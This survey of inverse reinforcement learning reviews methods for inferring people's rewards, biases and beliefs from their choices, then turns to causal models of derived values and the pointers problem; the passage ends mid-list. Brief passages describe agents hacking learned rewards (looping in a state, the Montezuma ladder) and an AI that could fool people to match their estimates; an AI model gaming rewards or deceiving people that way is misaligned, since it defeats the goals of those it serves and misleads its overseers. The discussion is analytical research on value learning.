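Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates repeatedly applying the Bellman equations. It takes an environment and a reward as input and produces a policy. When the rewards were known, they could adjust the network until its policies matched the demonstrator's. To infer an unknown reward, they could then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

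They tried this in two settings. In one, they knew the rewards for some tasks and trained the network on those first. In the other, they knew none of the rewards, so they pushed the network towards optimal planning, which keeps it from learning to minimise the opposite reward.

Learning the procedure could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results much more than learning the biases helped, even when some rewards were known. Shah and colleagues recommended combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about biases. More accurate neural planners would help, but an observer would still need assumptions to tell goals from mistakes.

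### Planning with familiar routines

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people as planning by combining routines they already know. To cross a city, someone might choose between walking and taking a taxi without ever considering a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An observer who sees them take the taxi should not conclude that they love riding in taxis. In the model, the person makes Boltzmann choices among single actions and longer routines, called options. The observer sees only the actions, so has to add up the probabilities of all the sequences of options that could have produced them.

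They first tested the model on a simulated taxi driver in a 5-by-5 grid. The driver loses 1 point for every move except moves into certain cells, which the observer has to identify. The driver knows some routes well, such as the way to a workplace next to a passenger stop, and uses them even when they involve a detour. An observer who ignores these routines has to explain the detours by inferring penalty-free cells that don't exist. As it saw more trips, that observer became more confident in rejecting the true reward.

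In a harder version, the observer did not know the driver's routines and had to consider many possible sets. After five trips, the hierarchical model assigned the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the standard model assigned it less than 0.03. These drivers were simulated to plan hierarchically, so the test shows what the observer can gain when its model of how the driver plans is correct.

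Cundy and Filan also used records of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. They assumed a reward of −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target. The options were routes to the pages that players visited most often, such as "United States" and "Europe". The model fitted the training games best with about 150 options. Cundy and Filan thought it plausible that a player would know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

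Each model was given the start of a game and had to distinguish the player's real target from a random page that was equally far away. Random guessing would be right half the time. The standard model averaged 62% and the hierarchical model 66%. The hierarchical model's accuracy was similar to that of an earlier method based on the text of the articles, but below that of the best method with hand-designed features.

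The gain is modest, but the test is good because the game records each player's true goal. We can therefore check the inferred goal directly, which we couldn't do by testing predictions of the next click. However, Cundy and Filan excluded games in which players used the back button, which removed many games where people noticed and corrected a mistake. They also gave the model the general form of the reward, so it only had to find the target.

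The method is hard to scale. The number of option sequences that could explain a set of actions can grow exponentially, and the number of possible sets of options grows even faster. Cundy and Filan's method could infer the taxi driver's routines but could not do the same for 150 options in Wikispeedia.

### Attention, foresight and learning

Recent work models other limits on people's decisions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on research into how people plan with a simplified picture of a task and tries to infer biases in what they pay attention to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people who may look further ahead in some states than in others. Such a model could describe walkers at the pond who think carefully at the edge of the ice but choose a lane without much thought.

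People can also change how they decide while an observer is watching. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), much earlier work on modelling people for reward inference assumes that their policies stay fixed. Some earlier researchers studied a person who learns while a robot helps, but they assumed the person was either noisily optimal or a greedy learner, and they did not try to infer the reward itself. The 2026 paper infers the reward under weaker assumptions about how the person learns. Someone new to the pond, for example, might try the ice one day and each of the lanes on the next two just to see what they are like. An observer who gave those first trips the same weight as later ones would mistake the person's curiosity for a preference.

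## Estimating what the person believes about the world

A driver can get to work in 20 minutes by a bridge or in 30 minutes by a road, and she takes the road. She may dislike the bridge enough to spend ten extra minutes avoiding it. Or she may think the bridge could be closed, which would add 40 minutes to her trip. If she thinks the chance of a closure is above 25%, she expects the road to be quicker on average. Both explanations fit her choice, but they predict different choices once someone tells her that the bridge is open. She will switch to the bridge if she was only worried about a closure, and stay on the road if she dislikes the bridge.

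Both explanations could also be partly true. Let p be the chance of closure she has in mind and d her dislike of going by the bridge, in minutes. She takes the road when d + 40p is greater than the time the bridge would save. Suppose an observer watches her in different traffic and finds that she switches to the bridge once the road takes more than 32 minutes. Then d + 40p = 12, and watching for longer will not reveal anything more. Every row below fits her behaviour:

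| Chance of closure she assumes | Dislike of the bridge | Road time at which she switches once told the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 20% | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 30% | None | 20 minutes |
| 50% | −8 minutes (she enjoys it) | 12 minutes |

If the bridge never closes and the observer assumes she knows this, the observer will pick the top row even if she is worried about closures. A belief model avoids this mistake, but it adds an unknown, p, and the choices still give only one equation.

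The observer can get a second equation by changing something she knows about. Suppose a new crossing opens nearby, so that a closure would delay her by only 20 minutes, and she now switches when the road takes 28 minutes. Then d + 20p = 8, which gives p = 20% and d = 4. It is simpler to tell her that the bridge is open. If she believes it, p becomes zero and her next switching point gives d directly.

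Even without a second equation, the observer can make some predictions. News that the bridge is open can only make it more attractive, so in every row she will take it when the road takes more than 32 minutes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of question for causal world models that include both how reward is assigned and how other variables are related. Behaviour only partly identifies such a model, but that can be enough for guarantees about particular new situations.

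### Any belief can fit the choices

The trade-off between belief and value is worse in larger problems. In the 100-cell grid with five moves, the choices left 100 of the reward's numbers undetermined even when the observer knew the transition law. If the observer must also infer the person's belief about where each move leads, that adds 49,500 unknown numbers, because each of the 500 combinations of cell and move needs 99 probabilities.

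Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that fits the observed policy under any transition law. The choices of a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy therefore rule out no belief about transitions unless the observer restricts the reward.

A common restriction lets the reward depend only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition, which depends on where actions lead, under which this restriction determines the reward up to a constant when the transition law is known. If the demonstrator plans with a private belief about transitions, the believed law must meet that condition, and the observer can't check whether it does because nobody has measured it.

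Observers usually avoid these extra unknowns by assuming a transition law. If the demonstrator plans with a law that differs from the assumed one for even one action in one state, the observer may infer a reward with the wrong best policies, whichever environment is used to judge them. Skalse and Abate show this in their Theorem 62, which, like their Theorem 52 on transfer, covers all three standard behaviour models.

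The reason is that the assumed and believed laws differ, so the environment used for judging must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from the believed law, Theorem 52 gives two rewards that produce the same choices but have different best policies in that environment, so the observer's answer must be wrong for one of them. If it matches the believed law, it differs from the assumed law, and the same theorem applies to the feasible set that the observer calculates.

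Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 73) that however small the error in the assumed transition law, no worst-case guarantee can bound the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards below 0.5. Two rewards at that distance are almost unrelated.

As with their results on transfer, the worst case depends on rewards of unlimited size. If an observer knows that a closure delays the driver by 40 minutes but misjudges her p by one percentage point, the error in d is 0.4 minutes. If a closure could delay her by 4,000 minutes, the same mistake would produce an error of 40 minutes.

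### Estimating belief and reward together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a problem with three unknowns: the demonstrator's reward, the demonstrator's belief about the transition law, and the real transition law. The observer has only records of states and actions. The method looks for the parameters that make the whole record most probable, by maximising

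sum over all steps of [ log π(a | s) + log T(s′ | s, a) ]

Here π is the soft policy for the reward and the belief, and T is the real transition law. The algorithm starts with a guess at the parameters and solves the soft Bellman equations under that guess. It then calculates how the soft Q values change with each parameter, adjusts the parameters to make the record more probable, and repeats.

In this general form, the places where the demonstrator ends up are evidence only about the true transition law, T. We have to infer both the reward and the demonstrator's belief from the choices alone, which generally isn't possible. Herman and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by assuming that the demonstrator knew T. Belief and reality then share the same parameters, so each recorded step is evidence about both.

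This assumption lets the observer learn about places the expert avoided. If an expert always walks around a forest, the record contains no steps through it, but the detour suggests that the forest is hard to cross. The expert may instead dislike forests, but the reward in the experiment could hardly represent that dislike, because it had only two weights, one for the brightness of each cell in a satellite image and one for the goal.

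In an experiment by Herman and colleagues, a simulated expert moved across a grid laid over a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in forest. The algorithm estimated the reward and 45 transition parameters together, and it needed far fewer demonstrations than a standard method that estimated the transition law first and then kept it fixed. Herman and colleagues also applied the learned reward and transition law to a second satellite image, and the combined method again predicted the expert's behaviour better. These results show that an expert's choices can improve an environment model, but they don't show whether the method can detect false beliefs, because the expert had none.

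*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* puts the assumption about the expert's accuracy into a single number, λ. It drops the separate estimate of the real transition law and maximises the average over recorded steps of

log π(a | s) + λ log B(s′ | s, a)

where B is the expert's believed transition law. With λ at 1, this is the same objective that Herman and colleagues used in their experiments. With λ at zero, the recorded outcomes have no influence on the estimated belief.

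The paper describes reward and belief as complementary, since an action can look attractive either because its reward is high or because the expert is too optimistic about where it leads. The λ term is meant to separate these explanations, but the paper claims only that it does so "to some extent".

This can fail, as with the March visitors to the pond, who believed that the ice held 99 times in 100. If q is the chance they give the ice of holding and x is their reward for falling in, their choices require 10q + (1 − q)x = 9.8. For any q below 1, some x satisfies this exactly, so the choices don't favour any belief over another. The estimate of q then depends only on the recorded crossings. For any λ above zero, however small, the best fit sets q to the ice's true chance of holding, 80%, and x to +9. This is the same mistake as assuming that the visitors knew about the thaw.

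The size of λ matters more when the choices themselves provide some evidence. In one experiment, an expert crossed a 5-by-5 grid to the top right corner, and the algorithm estimated how strongly the expert was aiming for each cell. The correct estimate for the corner was 100%. With λ at 0.001, the algorithm gave 21%, and the estimated belief included diagonal moves towards the goal, which the grid did not allow. The estimate for the corner rose to 43% with λ at 0.5 and was 41% with λ at 10. A two-stage method, which fitted the transition law first, gave 36%.

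A high λ also makes the algorithm cautious. It keeps the believed transition law accurate where there are records but doesn't constrain it elsewhere. The algorithm fits the expert best when its alternative plans look worse than what the expert did, so it learns to predict bad outcomes from actions that aren't in the records. On simulated robots, this caution helped the two versions of the method outperform the other algorithms in six of nine settings. But none of these tests involved a demonstrator with false beliefs, and finding suitable priors for biased human demonstrators remains future work.

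### Planning with a simplified picture

People can also misjudge the consequences of an action because they leave something out. They simplify their picture of a task to save effort, and this affects what they do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this simplified picture a construal. For example, someone who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement may stand in the bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that everyone knows about bike lanes could conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

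In a longer example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through buildings whose doors are unlocked. Alice doesn't know the doors are unlocked, so she gets her coffee at the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows they are unlocked and assumes that Alice does too will infer that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

Rane and colleagues make the construal a second unknown. For a recorded path ζ, a reward R and a construed transition law C, the observer calculates

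P(R, C | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, C) × P(R, C)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the path for someone who has that reward and plans with that construal. The second is the prior.

They borrow a bound on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The loss on the real task is at most

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms, and D is the largest difference between the real and construed transition laws for any action, adding up the differences over all outcomes. Suppose the person is wrong about one outcome by one percentage point, which makes D equal to 0.02. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 1.8 R_max, compared with a best possible total of at most 10 R_max. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 198 R_max, which is almost the largest difference that any two policies could have. The bound therefore offers little protection to an observer of someone who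 plans far ahead.

To see whether such losses happen in practice, Rane and colleagues used three small mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal, and blocks with notches that served as shortcuts. Simulated walkers either knew that they could walk through the notches or treated each block as a solid obstacle. In two of the mazes, a walker who ignored the notches could not reach the pink goal, so even one who preferred pink went to yellow twice and pink once.

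A standard algorithm confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint algorithm correctly inferred a preference for pink. The joint algorithm succeeded because it assumed that the same preference applied in all three mazes, and pink was reachable without a notch in one of them. It also had only two construals to consider. If the walker had appeared only in the other two mazes, the choice of goal would have fitted a preference for yellow just as well.

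Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people. At least 98% of people inferred the right preference for each of three walkers, and 70% did for the fourth, who preferred pink but ignored notches. Across the four walkers, people's answers correlated with the joint algorithm's at 0.970 and with the standard algorithm's at 0.757.

Four data points are very few for comparing correlations. The instructions also told participants that walkers always choose their preferred colour if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers may not be paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when told to consider it, but not how often they do so unprompted.

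The paper's title calls concept alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, but the mazes support a narrower claim. Each construal in the mazes is a different transition law over the same cells, so the algorithm only has to estimate which of two beliefs the person holds. Someone whose concepts divide up the world differently might not have the observer's states, and the observer would first have to find out what that person's states are. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded construal model like theirs would not be enough in the real world, where a person might overlook any of countless features.

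### Learning beliefs from known goals

An observer who already knows what someone wants can work out what they believe. If the observer of the March visitors knew that falling in was worth −10 to them, solving 10q − 10(1 − q) = 9.8 would give the correct answer, q = 99%. Reddy and colleagues use this to estimate a person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, and then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

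Reddy and colleagues use only states and actions to estimate how a person believes the world works. An ordinary environment model is learned from what happened after each action, which is no use here because the person may have expected something different. Instead, they look for a transition law that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, subject to the soft Bellman equation. Each task has its own reward and Q values, but all tasks share one believed transition law. In practice, the algorithm penalizes violations of the Bellman equation instead of enforcing it exactly.

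Even when the reward is known, observing a single task is not enough to identify what a person believes their actions do. If the person is heading for one target, a belief that every action leads straight there could explain whatever they do. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain how the person behaves with each of them. Reddy and colleagues also try a prior under which the person expects each action to lead to a state that some action can actually reach from the current one.

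They tested this on a grid of 49 cells, each the target of one task. The simulated user was wrong about what the buttons did and might, for example, press "left" when that button moved them down. The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The beliefs were easier to learn when the buttons were mixed up the same way in every cell than when the mix-up varied from cell to cell. In another test, a simulated user steered a moving object as if inertia did not exist, and the algorithm recovered this belief.

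Reddy and colleagues also used the grid to test inferring values. Standard IRL failed to learn the reward when it assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, but succeeded when it used the beliefs learned from the other tasks. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated reward and belief at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first and then the reward. Reddy and colleagues relate this to the fact that a person's reward can't be separated from their decision procedure. Their own algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

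They also recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites counted as a separate task, and the players often crashed. The algorithm compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that the players' actions fit a slower game better than the real one.

Reddy and colleagues used this to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the software worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the real action that would bring it closest to there. The players' rate of successful landings then rose significantly, and they crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

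The improvement suggests that the estimated physics captured something real about how people played, though not necessarily a belief. Someone with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower, and players managed only 18 actions a minute without help, compared with 84 with it. Reddy and colleagues note that people may also know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Assistance can work whether or not players are mistaken about the game's speed, but telling them the true speed would help only if they are, just as telling the driver that the bridge is open changes her route only if she was worried about a closure. The study also didn't infer any unknown values from its human players.

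### How much a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an agent's choices reveal its model of the environment if the agent can achieve enough different goals. They describe this as the missing one of three related problems. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, IRL uses a policy and a world model to find the goal, and their method uses a policy and known goals to find the world model.

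The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can observe the state fully and get from any state to any other, and the transition law stays the same over time. The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The method then estimates each transition probability P with an error of at most

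√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of a probability of 0.8 is off by at most 0.057. The same bound applies to an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose someone asks the driver to choose between two bets on her next 100 trips to the bridge. One pays if the bridge is open on more than k of them, and the other pays if it is open on k or fewer. If she thinks the bridge is open 80% of the time, she will prefer the first bet when k is below about 80 and the second when it is above. The point where she switches reveals her belief. Since she wants the payment either way, her dislike of the bridge doesn't affect where she switches.

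Richens and colleagues prove, however, that we can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that cares only about the next step, even if it performs perfectly.

The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which the agent still did well on average.

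The theorem recovers the real transition law because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. To estimate beliefs, an observer can instead assume that the agent does well according to its own world model. Richens and colleagues show that the same method then recovers the agent's subjective model with the same error bound. This version would also work for someone whose beliefs are consistently wrong, such as a driver who overestimates how often the bridge closes.

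Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract a world model from an artificial agent's Q values instead of its choices. Many reinforcement learning agents learn these values without ever learning an explicit transition law. For each goal g, the values should satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g) ]

where the sum is over next states. A learning agent normally gets its Q values from experience of P. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, keeps the Q values, policies and rewards fixed and adjusts P until the equation fits.

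Each goal gives one equation for the unknown probabilities of each action. If each action has only one possible outcome, one goal is enough for almost any reward function, because the observer only has to find the next state whose value satisfies the equation. If outcomes are random, the observer generally needs at least as many goals as there are states. Fewer are enough when each action has only a few possible outcomes. Crossing the pond can only lead to the shop or the water, so one goal is enough because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

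Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. They trained the agent on only four goals, each a target position for the arm's fingertip. Its Q values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted world model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal in Reacher itself, even when the goal was to reach a particular velocity, which the original agent had never been trained to do. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also had more accurate world models.

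In another test, one agent was trained to reach certain positions in a driving game and another to reach certain velocities. The world models extracted from them were almost the same, about 42 times closer to each other than to the real transition law. Agents can apparently have different goals and still share a world model. But the extracted models also shared most of their errors, so some of those errors may come from the extraction method and not from the agents.

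All of this requires knowing the rewards, and P-learning also requires the Q values. A programmer can read both from an artificial agent, but someone observing a person sees only choices, which at best reveal differences between Q values. Richens and colleagues' method needs only choices, but the observer has to set many long goals and see the choices made for each.

People also bring their own values to the goals they are given. Suppose the driver has the beliefs and tastes in the second row of the table, a 20% chance of closure and a dislike worth 4 minutes. To learn her beliefs, an observer hires her as a courier and pays her for each minute she saves, hoping that only time will matter to her. She still dislikes the bridge, and if the pay doesn't change how she weighs that against time, she still switches when the road takes 32 minutes. The observer attributes this entirely to worry about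 closures and infers that she believes the chance of closure is 30%. Applying that belief to her private trips, the observer concludes that she doesn't dislike the bridge. A navigation assistant using this result would send her over the bridge on a day when it is open and the road takes 22 minutes, although she would rather take the road.

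## Inferring one value from another through a causal model

An observer who knows that Miriam dreads the flu, and that she believes vaccination prevents it, can predict that she will value being vaccinated even if she has never visited a clinic. De Font-Reaulx proposes that, because people value many things as means to other things, an observer with a causal model can infer one value from another, much as observers infer values from actions in IRL. De Font-Reaulx offers this as a solution to the value generalisation problem, because a causal model can also cover outcomes to which the person has never reacted.

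The inference works in both directions. An observer who sees Miriam get the shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. In the other direction, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it threatens the cousin's health. In the same way, people predict that others would hate a catastrophe that has never happened.

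David Hume similarly observed in the eighteenth century that a man who exercises will say he does it for his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. De Font-Reaulx adds evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values. This evidence supports the idea that people derive some values from predicted consequences, but we can't infer from it how many.

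### What goes missing in ordinary IRL

De Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function records how much someone values each outcome but not why. It can assign one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it doesn't connect the two. If Miriam learns that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's strain, she should value being vaccinated less, but the utility function provides no way to work out how much less.

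This complaint is fair for a bare list of valued outcomes. A transition law supplies the missing connection, though, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that the world models used in reinforcement learning provide the basic tools. So the complaint applies mainly to observers who infer a single function and discard the model that explains it.

The other complaint, that IRL confuses reward with value, has some formal support. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a common way of learning rewards makes this mistake. People choose between short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes that they compare only the rewards within each stretch. But people also think about what comes next. If two steps start from the same state, a person will compare everything they expect to follow from each. With enough of these one-step comparisons to link all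 the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer stretches produce a mixture of reward and value.

The theorem does not cover IRL algorithms that model the person as looking ahead, because those algorithms explain each choice partly by future rewards. The theorem therefore supports de Font-Reaulx's complaint for one popular method but not for IRL in general.

Mixing even a little value into the learned reward can do a lot of harm. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent waits in a common starting state until it gets a chance to move on, passes through an unpleasant middle state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the chance of moving on is 1% per step. The best policy is to keep going round this loop, which takes 102 steps on average and earns about 0.97 per step. The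 middle state has a high value because the goal comes next, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. If the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, the agent maximizes it by staying in the middle state forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy could earn.

Potential shaping does not cause this problem. The shaping reward added credit to the fork at the pond and subtracted the same amount from the lanes, so the walker gained nothing overall. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the agent collects the extra reward at every step and never loses it later.

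They point to a similar failure in a 2018 study that trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. An assistant that treated each of Miriam's vaccinations as rewarding in itself might likewise keep booking more.

### A formula for derived values

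To keep reward and value apart, de Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, meaning its worth apart from its consequences, and the sum is over the outcomes x that o affects. Impact measures how much difference o makes through x:

Impact(o, x) = [ V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o) ] − [ V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o) ]

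The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. P is the person's subjective probability.

The paper gives no numbers for Miriam, but suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. Her risk is 10% without the shot and 4% with it, and the shot itself costs her 2 in time and discomfort. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6, so the shot is worth 6 − 2 = +4. The same calculation works for a nasal spray she has never heard of, and for a place where there is no flu:

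| Outcome | Risk without it | Risk with it | Impact | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 10% | 4% | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Nasal spray | 10% | 6% | 4 | 0.5 | +3.5 |
| Shot where there is no flu | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A learner that had stored only "being vaccinated is worth +4" could not infer a value for the spray. It would also recommend the shot where there is no flu.

An observer who doesn't know how much Miriam dislikes the flu can learn something about it from her choices. Let L be the number of points she would lose by having it. If she gets the shot, 0.06L must be at least 2, so L is at least 33. The spray is worth having whenever L is above 12.5, so the observer can predict that she would choose it over doing nothing. But she would prefer the shot to the spray only if L is above 75, and the observer can't tell whether it is from this one choice.

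De Font-Reaulx makes two corrections to the simple version of Impact. The first replaces P(x | o) with P(x | do(o)), the probability of x if someone brought o about without changing its causes. This matters because people who get vaccinated may also wash their hands more often, in which case their low rate of flu is only partly due to the vaccine. The second replaces conditional probabilities with the probabilities of statements such as "if Miriam were vaccinated, she would avoid the flu". In a standard causal network, the two corrections give the same number.

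The formula resembles the Bellman equation, but impact differs from Bellman value. Suppose a vaccine gave complete protection. The Bellman value of being vaccinated would be the same whether or not Miriam was already immune, since she wouldn't get the flu in either case. The impact of being vaccinated would be 10 if she wasn't immune and 0 if she was. The difference between the Bellman values of getting and not getting the shot equals this impact, so a planner that compares those values would make the same choices as one that uses impact.

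### Counting each consequence once

The formula gives the wrong value when one consequence causes another. Suppose the flu would certainly make Miriam miss a holiday. Of the 100 points she would lose by having the flu, 70 come from the illness itself and 30 from missing the holiday. The shot should still be worth +4, because splitting the loss this way only describes it in more detail, but the formula gives +7.6.

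This happens because the sum includes the holiday three times. The holiday has its own term, since the shot affects whether Miriam goes. It is also part of the value of having the flu and part of the value of not having the flu, which is now +30 because staying well saves the holiday. Leaving out the holiday's own term reduces the answer only to +5.8.

An observer can fix this by using intrinsic values inside Impact and adding up all the consequences, direct and indirect. The illness then contributes 0.06 × 70 = 4.2 and the holiday 0.06 × 30 = 1.8, which gives 6 − 2 = +4 again. De Font-Reaulx's corrections don't solve this problem because they change the probabilities but not how the values are added up. The repaired formula still assumes that intrinsic values add up, so it would fail if, for example, missing the holiday mattered less to Miriam when she was too ill to enjoy it.

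### Miriam's beliefs and the true risks

Suppose Miriam has read that the shot does nothing. Given what she believes, the shot is worth −2 to her, so she refuses it, although its true effect on her risk makes it worth +4. As with the March visitors to the pond, an observer who interpreted her refusal using the true risks would get her values wrong, concluding that she would lose less than 33 points by having the flu. The observer needs the true risks only to advise her.

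Miriam has never heard of the spray, so she has no beliefs about it. To predict how she would judge it if she came across it, the observer has to guess what she would believe by then. The observer can use the true figure of 6% if she would read the leaflet and trust it, but needs some other number if she distrusts nasal sprays. So for new outcomes, the observer needs to know how she would learn about them as well as what she believes now.

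De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, and leaves the question open. A causal model can at least separate the value of smoking given the smoker's beliefs from its value given the true risks. If the first is positive and the second is negative, the obvious response is to tell the smoker about the risks. A smoker who believes the warning and carries on gives the observer new evidence, perhaps that they enjoy smoking more than the observer thought. But telling people the truth may not be enough when much of what they care about depends on a false belief.

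### Where the derivation stops

Every chain of reasons has to end in something the person values for itself. The formula represents this value as r but doesn't provide a way to find it. De Font-Reaulx finds it empirically implausible that pleasure and pain account for all of r. An observer therefore has to infer r from ambiguous choices, and any error carries over into the values derived from it. If having the flu is worth −30 to Miriam instead of −100, the shot is worth −0.2 and the spray +0.7, so she should refuse the shot and accept the spray.

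It can also be hard to tell which values are derived. Many people would mind having a scorpion in a sealed glass tank by the bed, but an observer who thought that people dislike scorpions only because they are dangerous would predict that nobody would. De Font-Reaulx's prediction about Macron's cousin follows whether people dislike scorpions only for the danger or also in themselves, but the prediction about the tank depends on which is true.

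People may not know their own basic values either. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about its values. On this view, values are "fictional" in the way Harry Potter is. People can learn about them and be wrong about them, but their only evidence is the reward signals. If so, r in de Font-Reaulx's formula is not simply the reward signal, and asking people about their basic values would give the observer only their current best guess.

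De Font-Reaulx's paper reports no experiment. De Font-Reaulx mentions several Bayesian versions of IRL but knows of none that represent which values depend on which, and no implementation seems to have been published since. Bayesian models of theory of mind already infer people's beliefs and desires together from their actions, as in Rane and colleagues' mazes, but they would still need a way to connect one desire to another.

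### Values defined inside someone's own model

So far, the observer and Miriam have meant the same thing by "flu". But many people use the word for any illness with a fever. Suppose Miriam does too, and half of her 10% risk comes from other viruses, which the vaccine doesn't prevent. If the vaccine prevents three in five cases of influenza, it lowers her total risk only to 7%, and the shot is worth +1 instead of +4. A virologist's model would represent each virus separately and might have no variable for what Miriam calls flu.

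In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that most human values are about latent variables in people's models of the world, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People also care about the true state of these things, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

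An AI that overlooks this difference can infer the wrong values. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank worlds low when they notice mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports, but they miss the killings in worlds where the news doesn't cover them. The AI could conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

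Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could foresee the consequences. People lack the processing power, their models may be inaccurate, and an action may not fit into their models at all. Wentworth gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to people before modern times.

Choices also don't show how much people value things they cannot affect, such as the wind in Rolland and colleagues' grid. Wentworth gives the example of the happiness of strangers people will never meet. If people care about that happiness for its own sake, how much they value it can't be derived from their other values.

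An AI trying to help someone will therefore inherit the person's mistakes if it uses their world model, but the things they care about may not appear in a better one. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Concepts such as trees are easier to carry over, because trees follow a pattern that occurs in many places and helps with prediction. Even an alien with a very different world model could recognise them.

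In a review posted under Wentworth's essay, the reviewer objects that people don't have a fixed world model. Because people learn, the reviewer prefers to treat their model as a prior over many possible worlds, which means their values must be defined for every hypothesis in the prior. The reviewer suggests starting with a loose model that contains the things the person cares about, and requiring each detailed hypothesis to include a mapping from its states to states in the loose model. In Miriam's case, the loose model might contain "ill with a fever", and each theory of viruses would have to include a rule for which infections count as that state. This helps when a new theory refines the old concepts, but not when nothing in the new theory corresponds to them.

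Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as an example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An AI that represented each problem separately might have no variable for depression. It shouldn't respond by convincing people that their depression is cured or by going back to the cruder human model.

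As Demski describes it, Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and suggests that the AI should use models that people have reason to trust. For example, someone can believe that an expert psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, even if they couldn't follow the expert's theory. The AI's estimates should track the true state of what people care about, by the standards people use to decide who is reliable. They should not just match people's own estimates, because the AI could achieve that by fooling them. This replaces the problem of translating concepts with the problem of learning whom people would trust, and people can also be wrong about whom to trust.

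Demski also develops the ghost example. Suppose someone's moral outlook centres on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy, and they justify honesty, hard work and family loyalty in those terms. Demski lists three ways they could respond on learning that there are no ghosts:

- keep the values and drop the explanation;
- drop every value they had explained by ghosts, and keep what remains, such as physical pleasure and beauty;
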